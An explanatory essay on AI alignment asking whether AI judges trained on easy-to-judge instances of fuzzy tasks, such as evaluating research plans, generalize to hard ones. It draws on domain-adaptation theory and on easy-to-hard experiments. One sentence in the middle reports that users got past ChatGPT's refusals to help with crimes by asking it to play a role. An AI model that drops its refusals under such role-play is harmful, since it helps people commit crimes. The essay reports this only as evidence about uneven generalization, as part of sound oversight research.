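# Why easy instances of fuzzy judgment tasks may be a different task from the hard ones

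## The argument and the terms it uses

Much of the work that people would like to hand to AI systems, such as choosing between research plans, has no clear test of success. Suppose the head of a laboratory asks an AI system which of two routine experiments to run. Both use a method the laboratory knows well and address a question others have studied, but one lacks a control group. An experienced colleague can check the system's choice in a few minutes, and most colleagues would give the same verdict. Suppose she then asks the system to choose between two unfamiliar research programmes, each based on untested ideas, whose worth will become clear in about ten years. She could word the request almost the same way, but this time her colleagues disagree, and she has no good reason to trust the majority.

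The laboratory head has to decide how far the system's good choices between routine experiments should reassure her about its choices between research programmes. Some AI safety researchers hope that good judgment carries over from easy cases to hard ones, so that people can train and test AI systems on the cases they can judge and rely on the systems for the rest. The opposing argument is that routine experiments are easy to judge because of features that research programmes lack, and that these features also change what a good choice depends on. If that is right, choosing between experiments and choosing between research programmes are different tasks, even though the laboratory head calls them by the same name.

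### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, easy and hard instances

A crisp task has a verifiable result and a right answer that experts agree on. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. The distinction goes back to a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the distinction as a spectrum.

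Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, since people can judge prose reliably without being able to specify what makes it good. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment of the output is systematically flawed, which is a stronger condition than noise. Adding reviewers would cancel out most independent errors, but if the reviewers share a mistaken idea of what good work looks like, adding more of them only increases confidence in the wrong verdict.

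Instances within a single task can be divided in the same way, as the laboratory example shows. An easy instance is one that people judge reliably, and a hard instance is one on which their judgment is unreliable or systematically wrong. Neither term refers to how much effort the work takes. A proof may take years to find even though a computer can check it in seconds, while a ten-year forecast can be written in a minute but not graded that day. An easy label is a human verdict on an easy instance, used to train or test a judge.

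### Why anyone wants easy labels

Developers train chat models partly on human judgments. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chat model. This method depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which they cannot do reliably for the hardest work that capable systems produce.

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, described this problem by contrasting health advice with the board game Go. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can learn from wins and losses alone and come to play moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Health advice has no such automatic signal, and Cotra called tasks like this "fuzzy". (Her sense is a little wider than the one above, since doctors may well agree about advice that no program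 can score.) A language model trained on a great deal of medical text might be able to give better advice than strangers on the internet do. The natural way to draw out that ability is to have people demonstrate or grade good advice, but it is not obvious how to continue once the model could give better advice than its graders can recognise. Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which means choosing a task where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments.

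Another response is to rely on easy labels. In 2023 Jan Leike co-led a team at OpenAI that was working on aligning systems far more capable than people. He told Daniel Filan, in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that part of the team was studying how models generalize from easy tasks that people can supervise to harder tasks that people struggle to supervise. The team hoped to train a reward model on tasks where people are confident of their verdicts, get it to generalize to harder tasks, and use it for training on those. Leike wanted accuracy on the hard problems to be about as good as if the model had trained on correct answers to them, which by assumption nobody has. Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model trained only on easy instances does on hard ones.

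This was a change of plan for Leike, who said he had earlier wanted the cases people check to come from the same distribution as the cases they don't check. Neural networks generalize less well when the distributions differ, and researchers poorly understand how they do it. A developer can meet that condition by checking cases drawn at random, but the sample will include hard cases, and the labels on those are bad. Keeping only the cases that people judge reliably gives good labels, but the sample no longer represents the unchecked cases.

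Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduced the problem to a question with two possible answers, where one is correct but the developer doesn't know which. Examples are whether a statement is true, or whether a human was harmed during an AI agent's long series of actions. He said that companies can mostly pay people to answer such questions for now, but that this will eventually stop working. Sandwiching will stop working too, because at some point there will be nobody left to hire who knows better. He named two broad ways forward: training AI systems that help people judge, and generalizing from tasks that people can already supervise well.

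Bowkis and colleagues use the term "training proxy" for an easier-to-supervise task that stands in for the one a developer cares about. In their example, a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A set of easy instances is a training proxy that looks unusually safe because it seems to be the same task as the hard instances. However, Leike's team, in its experiments, called a problem easy when a small model got it right. This defines easy problems as ones that are easy to solve, while the doubts about the plan concern whether answers are easy to judge.

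### The argument in steps

1. On a fuzzy task, people judge some instances reliably and others unreliably or with a systematic error.
2. The instances that people judge reliably are not a random draw. They are easy because of certain features: low novelty, a familiar context, a short causal chain, low stakes.
3. Hard instances mostly lack these features, which is a large part of why they are hard.
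4. The same features affect what the right answer depends on. A criterion (the rule, stated or not, by which a judge decides which answer is better) can therefore give right answers where the features are present and wrong answers where they are absent.
5. Easy labels cannot separate a criterion that holds everywhere from one that holds only on easy instances, because both fit the labels equally well.
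6. So easy labels carry little information about hard instances, however accurate the labels are, and whether a developer uses them to train a judge or to test one.

Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition, and the selection in step 2 happens in practice. Anthropic, for instance, built its benchmark of research judgment around cases on which people agree. Whole tasks are selected in a similar way. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that tasks that are hard to grade tend to be left out of benchmarks, so benchmarks underrepresent fuzzy tasks.

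Step 4 is an empirical claim, and it can hold for one task and fail for another. An instance can be harder to judge without the criterion changing. For example, a bus is harder to recognize in a blurred photograph taken at night than in a sharp one taken at noon, but what counts as a bus is the same in both.

Step 5 is weak because it assumes that a judge has only the labels to go on. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it a label. Leike told Filan he hoped this kind of training might draw out the model's own best beliefs about what is true, whereas ordinary human feedback rewards whatever sounds true to the person grading. A few easy labels might be enough to pick out a sound criterion that the model had already learned, even if they could never have taught it. He also gave two examples of how unevenly training carries over. OpenAI trained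 an early instruction-following model almost entirely on English examples, and it followed instructions in other languages as well. The company also trained ChatGPT to refuse help with crimes, but users got around the refusals by asking it to play a role. Leike did not know why following instructions had carried over to new cases and refusing had not, and he doubted that anyone did.

### What makes an instance easy to judge

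A reviewer who reads a routine proposal can compare it with many earlier ones whose results are known. Resemblance to past successes is a decent guide for these proposals, and a judge trained on them will learn to reward it. A highly novel proposal has no such precedents, and resemblance to past successes may even count against it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, a belief that Bowkis and colleagues cite as a case of bad collective judgment. A referee in 1890 who asked whether each optics paper fitted with the aether would probably have judged the routine ones sensibly, but the same question would have led him to reject special relativity fifteen years later.

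In a familiar context, the judge relies on background facts without noticing them. A doctor in London can reliably grade the advice to rest and wait a few days with a mild fever, which is good advice for most of her patients. The same advice is dangerous in a region where malaria is common, even if the symptoms and wording are identical. The doctor never had to consider malaria risk in London because it didn't vary there, so labels collected only in London don't train a model to take it into account.

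Causal chains vary in length within most kinds of work. A programmer can judge a small software repair by running the program and seeing whether the fault is gone, and the answer depends on the code. To judge a redesign of the whole system, she would have to know how other people will build on it over several years, what they will misunderstand, and what the company will need by then. Each further link in the chain adds causes that had no bearing on the repair. Training on research judgment also faces this difficulty. Leike told Filan that developers need not wait for a research project to end before they reward a model for proposing it, because a person can say at once whether the direction looks good. That shortens the chain, but the reward then depends on whether the project appeals to an expert today rather than on whether it succeeds.

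Low stakes make judging easier mainly because people can try something and see what happens. Leike gave the example of an AI agent's plan that might injure someone, which he would not want to test by carrying it out. But stakes also change what counts as good. An occasional absurd film recommendation does no harm, so the average matters, but for a system that controls a hospital's drug supply, one failure in ten thousand may matter more than everything else it does. Easy labels on ordinary film recommendations would reward a good average, which a system can achieve with almost any rate of rare disasters.

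An instance can also be easy because the options are far apart in quality or severity, a distance called the margin. Anyone can tell a well-argued essay from an incoherent one, but examiners may disagree about which of two good essays is better. Unlike the other four sources of ease, a wide margin may not change the criterion. The examiners may want the same things from both good essays and only have trouble seeing which has more of them. The argument is therefore weakest when margin is the only source of ease.

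When two answers differ widely in quality, cruder criteria also pick the better one. Counting spelling mistakes would be enough to tell a coherent essay from an incoherent, misspelled one, so a judge that had learned only to count them would look excellent until it had to compare two essays without mistakes. Developers sometimes create a wide difference on purpose. Leike described planting a flaw in an AI system's answer, which makes the altered version very probably worse than the original, even though nobody knows how good the original was. He warned that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that making them natural is difficult.

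### A strong and a weak version

Suppose an AI judge agrees with 95 of 100 easy labels on a task with two options, where guessing would get 50. On the weak version of the argument, its developer should expect clearly fewer right answers in 100 hard instances than the 95 her test score suggests, say 70 (an invented figure), because easy labels carry much less information about hard instances than the labels' own accuracy suggests. On the strong version, they carry almost none, so the score should hardly change whatever estimate she had before the test. The judge could even get fewer than 50 right if the criterion that fits the easy instances tends to give the wrong answer on the hard ones, as it would have for the referee faced with relativity.

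The strong version holds only if easy instances lack almost everything that decides hard ones and the judge has no other source of knowledge for the labels to draw on. The weak version requires only that easy instances lack some of what decides hard ones. If the strong version is right, a developer could do about as well without easy labels. If only the weak version is right, they are worth collecting, and the practical problem is finding out how much to discount them.

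### Several ways of being hard to verify

The phrase "hard to verify", often used for all the difficult cases, covers several situations, and the argument applies to some more than others. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make it easier to train an AI system on a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality with little noise, and it is easy to rank solutions by quality. A task can lack any one of these and have the rest.

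The argument is weak when checking answers is expensive but possible. Repeating a large experiment may take a laboratory a year, but a developer with enough money can pick some hard instances at random, pay for the right answers, and test the judge on those instead of relying on easy cases.

Some hard instances are slow cases, where the right answer arrives later, through outcomes or further work. These answers can be used to test a judge on old questions that have since been settled, provided the model has not already been exposed to the answers. They are much less useful for training a system on questions that are new this year.

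In contested cases, it may be unclear what the judge is supposed to get right. If experts disagree because they want different things from research, then the easy instances are those where their aims agree, and labels on those instances cannot show how to weigh the aims when they conflict. The argument still applies fully to these cases, although a "wrong answer" is harder to define.

For some tasks, a check is possible but too dangerous to run. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and suggests that the lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. Other tasks may rest on reasoning that people cannot follow at all. For these, a developer cannot get labels for the hard cases by paying for them or by waiting, so she has to judge the system from easier cases or from some understanding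 of how it generalizes.

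## How much a label on an easy case can tell about a hard one

Calling hard instances a different task has to mean that a learner who sees only the easy ones cannot work out the right verdicts on the hard ones. In another sense, they are all one task. If every research proposal has a right verdict, whether or not anyone knows it yet, then a single list could pair every proposal, routine or novel, with its verdict.

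Whether this is true depends on the learner as well as on the list. Someone who already has a good idea of what makes research valuable may need only a few verdicts on easy proposals to confirm it and settle the hard ones. But someone who is open to any rule, including rules that treat every proposal separately, learns nothing about the next proposal, easy or hard, from any number of verdicts.

### When the rule stays the same and when it changes

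Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways the cases a model is used on can differ from those it was trained on. In covariate shift, the inputs differ but the rule linking them to answers stays the same. In concept shift, the rule changes, so the same input can have one right answer in training and another in use. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning method, since no method can cope with arbitrary changes to the rule.

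For the London doctor who advises rest for a mild fever, whether the rule changes where malaria is common depends on what her records include. If the records state where each patient lives, one rule covers everyone (rest in London, a malaria test where malaria is common) and only the mix of patients changes. If the records list only symptoms, identical entries call for different advice in the two places, so the rule changes. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) makes the general point that a rule that is stable for a full description of the inputs may not be stable for a summary of them unless the summary keeps all the information.

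A developer can therefore often turn concept shift into covariate shift by adding detail to the description, but this guarantees very little. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, imagined evenly spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points are labelled and their answer is always "no", while the even-numbered points are unlabelled and their answer is always "yes". The same rule covers both groups, because no point belongs to both and so no point has two answers. But a learner that can only divide the line at a single cutoff would fit the labels perfectly and get almost every unlabelled point wrong.

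### Why reweighting needs overlap

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. The developer gives each kind of easy instance a weight equal to its share among the hard instances divided by its share among the easy ones. If animal experiments make up 2% of the easy proposals and 20% of the hard ones, each easy label on an animal experiment gets a weight of ten. Once every kind is weighted this way, the labelled sample has the same mix as the hard proposals.

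This works if the rule is the same in both groups and every kind of hard instance also occurs among the easy ones, which is called overlap. If no easy proposal involves animals, the developer has no animal proposals to count ten times. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) explains that a kind of case that is common in the target group but very rare among the labelled cases gets a very large weight, so a few labels can decide the result. Overlap also becomes less likely as the descriptions of cases get more detailed. Statisticians are still working on this. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the weights stay below some limit or that the researcher knows them exactly.

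If the description includes everything that makes an instance easy, easy and hard instances can't overlap, because no instance is both. The developer can restore overlap with a coarser description, such as topic and method only, but this may leave out the feature that changes the answer, as when the doctor's records omit the region. A coarse description is safe only if the features it omits don't affect the right answer, as with the sharpness of a photograph of a bus.

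Reweighting can even make predictions worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues showed this with a pair of examples, restated here with scores from 0 to 100. The learner picks a cutoff and answers "yes" below it and "no" above it. The labels are "yes" up to 85, "no" from 85 to 95, and "yes" again above 95, and all the target instances lie above 95. The cutoff that best fits the labels overall is 85, which gives "no" for every target. Reweighting puts the weight on the labels above 95, so the learner answers "yes" for every target instead. If the right answer for the targets is "yes", reweighting turns complete failure into complete success, and if it is "no", it does the reverse. The learner sees the same labels and unlabelled targets in both cases, so it can't tell which case it is in.

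### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a learner can do on new cases. Applied to easy and hard instances, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads:

error on hard instances ≤ error on easy instances + divergence + λ

The divergence measures how differently two rules can disagree on easy and hard instances. Any two rules the learner could end up with disagree at one rate on easy instances and at a possibly different rate on hard ones, and the divergence is the largest gap between those rates for any pair of rules. (The paper defines it as twice this gap and then halves it in the formula.) The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on easy instances and error on hard ones that any single rule available to the learner achieves.

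The proof starts with easy instances, where the learner's rule and the best joint rule can't disagree very often if both are accurate. On hard instances they can disagree more often, but the divergence limits how much more. The learner's error rate on hard instances is therefore at most the best joint rule's known error rate there plus the rate at which the two rules disagree.

The last two terms correspond to two possible meanings of "a different task". If λ is large, no rule available to the learner works well on both easy and hard instances, so it cannot find a good one from easy labels. If λ is small but the divergence is large, a rule that works on both exists, but the learner may not find it from easy labels. A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled examples, but estimating λ requires knowing the right answers to some hard instances.

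Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected the labelling rules in the two settings to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for one of their examples, adapting a spam filter to a new user, since people largely agree about what spam is. But if judging hard research proposals is a different task from judging easy ones, the expectation doesn't hold there.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues then found that, even when the rule stays the same, no method is guaranteed to succeed without labels from the target cases unless both the divergence and λ are small. A method without that guarantee may still succeed. A large neural network can probably represent two rules that agree on every easy instance and disagree on every hard one. The divergence is then 100%, and the limit allows any result from perfect to useless. Estimating the likely result requires comparing the rules that the learner might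 plausibly adopt.

### Two criteria and how many labels it takes to separate them

Suppose an AI judge of research proposals could have learned to look for either true merit (criterion A) or a familiar cue, such as resemblance to past successes (criterion B). The two criteria give different verdicts on 2% of easy instances and 45% of hard ones. Random errors affect 5% of the labels on easy instances and 30% of those on hard ones. These figures are invented.

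A label is evidence about which of A and B is right only when they disagree on the instance. If A is the true criterion, the label on an easy disagreement matches A 95% of the time. A label that matches A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 95/5, or 19, and a label that matches B divides them by 19. Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into amounts of evidence that can be added, measured in nats. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so a label on an easy disagreement gives 2.94 nats for A 95% of the time and 2.94 nats against it the other 5%, an average of 2.65 nats for A. Only 2% of easy instances are disagreements, so the average over all easy labels is 0.053 nats per label.

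On a hard instance where there is disagreement, a label changes the odds by a factor of only 70/30 and gives 0.34 nats on average. But disagreements make up 45% of hard instances, so a label gives 0.153 nats when averaged over all hard instances.

| | Easy instances | Hard instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B disagree on | 2% | 45% |
| Random errors in labels | 5% | 30% |
| Average evidence for A per label | 0.053 nats | 0.153 nats |
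| Labels needed to go from even odds to 20 to 1 | about 57 | about 20 |

An easy label gives less evidence than a hard one, but easy labels are still better value if a hard label costs more than three times as much. Easy labels have so little noise that one would give slightly more evidence than a hard label if A and B disagreed on 6% of easy instances rather than 2%.

These are averages, and the amount of evidence varies from one batch of easy labels to another. A batch of 57 contains about one instance on average where the two criteria disagree, but it has roughly a one in three chance of containing none, in which case the odds don't change. It takes about 149 easy labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. A developer who can state both criteria can label fewer instances by looking for easy ones where the criteria disagree and labeling only those. Two such labels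 would usually be enough.

There will normally be more than one misleading cue, but the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of cues. If there are a thousand cues, each disagreeing with merit on 2% of easy instances and each as likely as merit at the start, it takes about 187 easy labels on average to make merit 20 times as likely as all of them together.

How often a rival disagrees with merit on easy instances matters far more. If the rate is 0.1% instead of 2%, it takes about 1,130 easy labels to reach odds of 20 to 1, which is still feasible for a company that buys labels in bulk. If the rate is zero, no number of easy labels is enough. Johansson and colleagues gave an example with two features, one of which determines the answer. In the labelled cases the features always have opposite signs, so a learner can predict every label from either one. In the target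 cases they always have the same sign, so the rule based on the wrong feature fails every time.

Ordinary test scores can hide the difference between A and B. A judge that follows A matches 95% of the easy labels, and one that follows B matches 93.2%. A developer would barely notice that gap on a test of a few hundred instances. On hard instances, the first judge is always right and the second is right 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If A and B are the only rules available, the limit from the previous section for B is an easy error of 2%, plus a divergence of 43 points, plus a λ of zero, which equals its actual hard error of 45%. For A, the limit is 43%, but its actual error is zero.

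This assumes that the labellers make mistakes at random. Suppose instead that they rely on the familiar cue, and so mislabel exactly the 2% of easy instances where A and B differ. Their labels are now 98% accurate, which is better than before, but they all match B. A learner designed for 5% random errors will reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of B, the wrong criterion, after about 51 labels, and further labels will raise those odds.

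D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, similarly distinguished two ways trained models fail. In structural failures, the training data favour the wrong rule. They cited a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. In failures from underspecification, the data fit a good rule and a bad one equally well, and arbitrary details of training decide which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such details, such as the random numbers used at the start. In applications ranging from medical imaging to language, the models scored equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

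This suggests a check that needs no labels on hard instances. A developer can train several judges on the same easy labels, changing only the random starting point, and compare their verdicts on hard instances. If the judges often disagree, the easy labels don't determine those verdicts. If they agree, she learns less, because they may all have picked up the same wrong cue.

The rarity of informative easy cases is therefore not enough to support the strong version of the argument, that easy labels carry almost no information about hard instances. Rarity increases the number of labels needed, but often to a manageable number. The strong version holds only if merit and the misleading cue agree on practically every easy instance, or if labellers make systematic mistakes where the two differ. Even then, the starting odds matter. The example started from even odds and needed 57 easy labels. A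 learner that starts at 100 to 1 against merit needs about 143, and one that starts at 100 to 1 in favour needs none. A pretrained model may already have the right concept, which would put it closer to the learner that needs none.

### Which instances end up with labels

How often two criteria disagree on the labelled instances depends on how instances get labels. A developer who keeps only the proposals that people can check may remove most of the instances on which the criteria disagree.

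Lenders have a similar difficulty, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting it as a graduate student consulting for a company that made small loans. Loan officers decided on the applications, and the company recorded repayments on the loans they approved. If an AI system would have refused one of those loans, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid. He couldn't check the system's choice to approve a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made.

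Without further assumptions, an evaluator can give only a range for cases like these, from the worst possible outcome to the best. Suppose 70% of the proposals an AI judge will see are easy, and it gets 95% of those right. If nothing is known about the other 30%, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. A larger test on easy proposals would estimate the 95% more precisely but would not narrow the range.

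Filling the gap by reweighting runs into the overlap problem again. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the usual corrections require every case to have some chance of receiving a label. Whatever a model learns about cases with no such chance is extrapolation, which may or may not be correct. They studied 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome, whether the child was later living away from home, was available only for the referrals that call workers chose to investigate.

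In the real data, a model trained on the investigated reports seemed to extrapolate tolerably well, giving fairly low risk scores to reports that workers had confidently set aside. In a partly simulated version, where workers correctly set aside many more reports, the model did not generalize to them, and tests that used only the investigated cases did not reveal this failure.

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' decisions as the missing labels where experts consistently decide the same way. This makes sense for the hotline because the unlabelled cases include the ones that experts find easiest. The laboratory head has the opposite problem. Her proposals lack reliable labels because experts can't judge them. The method also assumes that experts who agree are right, but experts can share a misconception, as nineteenth-century physicists did about the aether. De-Arteaga and colleagues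 left such cases to future work.

Selection can also depend on the answer itself. Statisticians call such labels "missing not at random". Suppose a proposal is bad whenever it contains a serious flaw, and reviewers can see only some flaws. They label the proposals with visible flaws "bad". Proposals with only hidden flaws either go unlabelled because the reviewers are unsure, or get a favourable label by mistake. Every proposal labelled "bad" then has a visible flaw, and a judge trained on these labels may learn to look only for visible flaws. Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias, in which a test looks more accurate than it is because researchers evaluated it on clear-cut patients.

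AI benchmarks are short of fuzzy tasks because of the same kind of selection. *Benchmarking Real Work* says this shortage matters most for the longer tasks in collections such as HCAST, a widely used software benchmark, because long software projects involve more unclear goals and results that are hard to check. The essay adds that AI systems do especially well on tasks where they can measure their own progress, because such tasks also make good training material. These tasks would then be over-represented in both training and testing, and scores would overstate what the systems can do in ordinary work.

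This biases the results only if fuzziness lowers success in a way that a task's length doesn't already capture. The direct evidence for that is thin, because the essay offers only the informal observation that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. The sampling problem is more widely recognized. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares relying on benchmarks to searching under a streetlight, and extends the criticism to GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark that hundreds of experts helped make realistic.

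One way to reduce the bias is to make fuzzy work faster to grade. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that an engineer save the state of a project and a short statement of her aims before she begins a piece of work. After she finishes, an AI system attempts the same work, and she judges whether its result could have replaced hers. The essay predicts that grading would take less than 5% of the time the work took, because she has just thought through the problem. This would turn some hard instances into easy ones, but it wouldn't help with strategy documents or exploratory research, which the essay acknowledges are still difficult to grade.

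### Whether the argument proves too much

A critic can object that this reasoning, if it worked, would rule out all learning. Any finite set of labels fits infinitely many criteria, and some of those will mislabel the next case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". In the version in Neth's *Random Emeralds*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, but nobody concludes that the unseen ones are blue.

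Saul Kripke's "quus" is the arithmetical counterpart. It gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has given the same answers as a person using quus would. Kripke used the example to ask what makes it true that she meant plus, but it also supports the critic. If past cases were worthless whenever a rival rule also fit them, nobody could learn the colour of emeralds or how to add.

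The reply is that emeralds and research proposals differ in how the observed cases relate to the rest. An emerald's colour doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked at it. *Counterfactuals and Grue* traces several versions of a popular answer to Goodman based on the claim that an observed emerald would still have been green, but not grue, if nobody had observed it. Neth similarly argues that if people come across emeralds at random, and being green is independent of when someone observes them, then the grue hypothesis deserves a low prior probability.

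If the argument about research proposals is right, easy labels on them meet neither of Neth's conditions. The labelled proposals are not a random sample, because people chose them for being easy to judge. Their lack of novelty, which makes them easy, also affects whether the familiar cue, resemblance to past successes, is a good guide. The counterfactual test gives the same result. If a routine proposal that resembles past successes had been highly novel instead, a low score for resemblance would not have counted against it in the same way.

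Philosophers dispute whether counterfactuals can solve Goodman's puzzle, and Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, raises a worry about all such solutions. But the reply requires only that people can sometimes tell, from what they know of a subject, whether a feature that makes cases easy to check also affects the right answer. Doctors know that where a patient lives affects how to treat a fever, even if they have no general account of why people are entitled to expect green emeralds.

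The same test can also count against the argument. Small sums are easier to check than large ones, but the rule for adding them is the same. Hard instances of this kind may need more skill, but there is no special reason to expect a criterion learned from the easy ones to fail on them. Someone who wants to dismiss a set of easy labels therefore has to name the feature that made them easy and give some reason to think the right answer depends on it.

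The two ideas also differ in how likely a learner is to adopt them. "Grue" is so contrived that no one would adopt it without being told about it, so we can expect both people and AI systems to ignore it from the start. "Resembles past successes" is an ordinary idea, and probably simpler than merit. A learner that favors simple rules would reject "grue" without any labels, but it might well settle on "resembles past successes".

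## Exam and puzzle questions graded by difficulty

Researchers can test what a model learns from easy examples if they have questions at several levels of difficulty and the right answers to all of them. School exams, mathematics competitions and chess puzzles have both. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on easy questions, test it on hard ones, and compare it with the same model trained on hard questions or given no training. If the strong version of the argument held for these questions, a model trained on the easy ones would hardly improve on the hard ones.

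In several experiments from 2023 and 2024, training on easy questions often improved performance on hard ones. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results no longer show what AI can do, but they are still the main experimental evidence against the argument that easy instances may be a different task from hard ones. A more detailed study from November 2025 found much less transfer, partly because it measured difficulty differently.

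### From school questions to college questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses four public sets of questions. ARC contains American school science questions, GSM8k contains school arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. The fourth set consists of high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The paper sorts the questions by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and several other measures.

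Most of their results come from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in the version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the main experiment they left the model itself unchanged and put eight or ten solved questions in front of each test question. They then calculated what they called the supervision gap recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy after none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy after none)

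All these accuracies are on hard questions. Suppose a model gets 50% of college questions right with no examples, 60% after college examples and 58% after high-school examples. The high-school examples then recover 80% of the gap between 50% and 60%.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 | 96% (± 10) |
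| MMLU | high school | college | 97% (± 59) |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 72% (± 93) |
| GSM8k | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% (± 60) |

These figures are high, but only the one for ARC is precise. The interval for MMLU starts at 38%, and the one for StrategyQA includes zero. The gaps are also fairly small for some of the tests. On the MMLU questions at both levels combined, the model got 48% right without examples and 57% with ten, while guessing would get 25%. Most of its success therefore didn't depend on labels, easy or hard, and the high percentage for MMLU is a share of the modest improvement that labels added.

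Transfer weakened when the researchers increased the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions. They gave the model school science examples from ARC and tested it on the college questions from MMLU. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues also compared labels for easy and hard questions under a fixed budget. If hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions more often than not. On MMLU, training on easy questions also worked better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer easy labels for exam questions even when hard ones are available.

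### Judges trained on easier mathematics

The models in that experiment answered questions, but the plan Leike described needs a model that judges answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained such judges in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Their models were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics.

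One model learned to write solutions and another, the judge, learned to score them, both from easy problems only. The judge scored each step of a solution as well as the final answer. The first model wrote many solutions to each hard problem, and the researchers chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the judge's scores. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger models reached 52.5% on a test of 500 problems from all five levels. Plain majority voting over 256 attempts had reached between 43% and 46%. Sun and colleagues report that the judge helped more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

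They had less success when they used the judge's scores to train the smaller model further. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. When the model started from better example solutions, its accuracy on hard problems went from 14.9% to 16.0%. The published averages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the two gains on hard problems were roughly seven problems and three problems. These small gains may be due more to the model than to the easy labels, because a model of the same size trained on solutions from all five levels solved only 13.7% of the hard problems.

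The method also worked for programming. A judge trained on introductory exercises chose the best of 16 attempts at each harder, job-interview-style problem. With this selection, a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 10.7% of the problems, up from 3.3% with a single attempt.

Sun and colleagues expected judges to transfer better than solvers because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Scoring a solution step by step probably helps too. A hard problem may need a longer solution whose steps are no harder to check than those in an easy problem, so a judge that scores steps may encounter little that is new. But nobody knows how to divide the worth of a research programme into steps that a reviewer can check one at a time.

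### Chess puzzles

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from the OpenAI team that Leike co-led, tested training on easy examples in an appendix, using chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The site treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, and rates both on the Elo scale used for chess players. A puzzle's rating therefore reflects how often people of known strength fail to solve it.

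The researchers trained models of various sizes from the GPT-4 family to give the best first move in puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They usually used 50,000 puzzles. Training on these easy puzzles raised the models' average score over all puzzles. With cutoffs of 900 and 1200, the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more. But on puzzles rated 2000 and above, the trained models did about as well as untrained ones or slightly worse.

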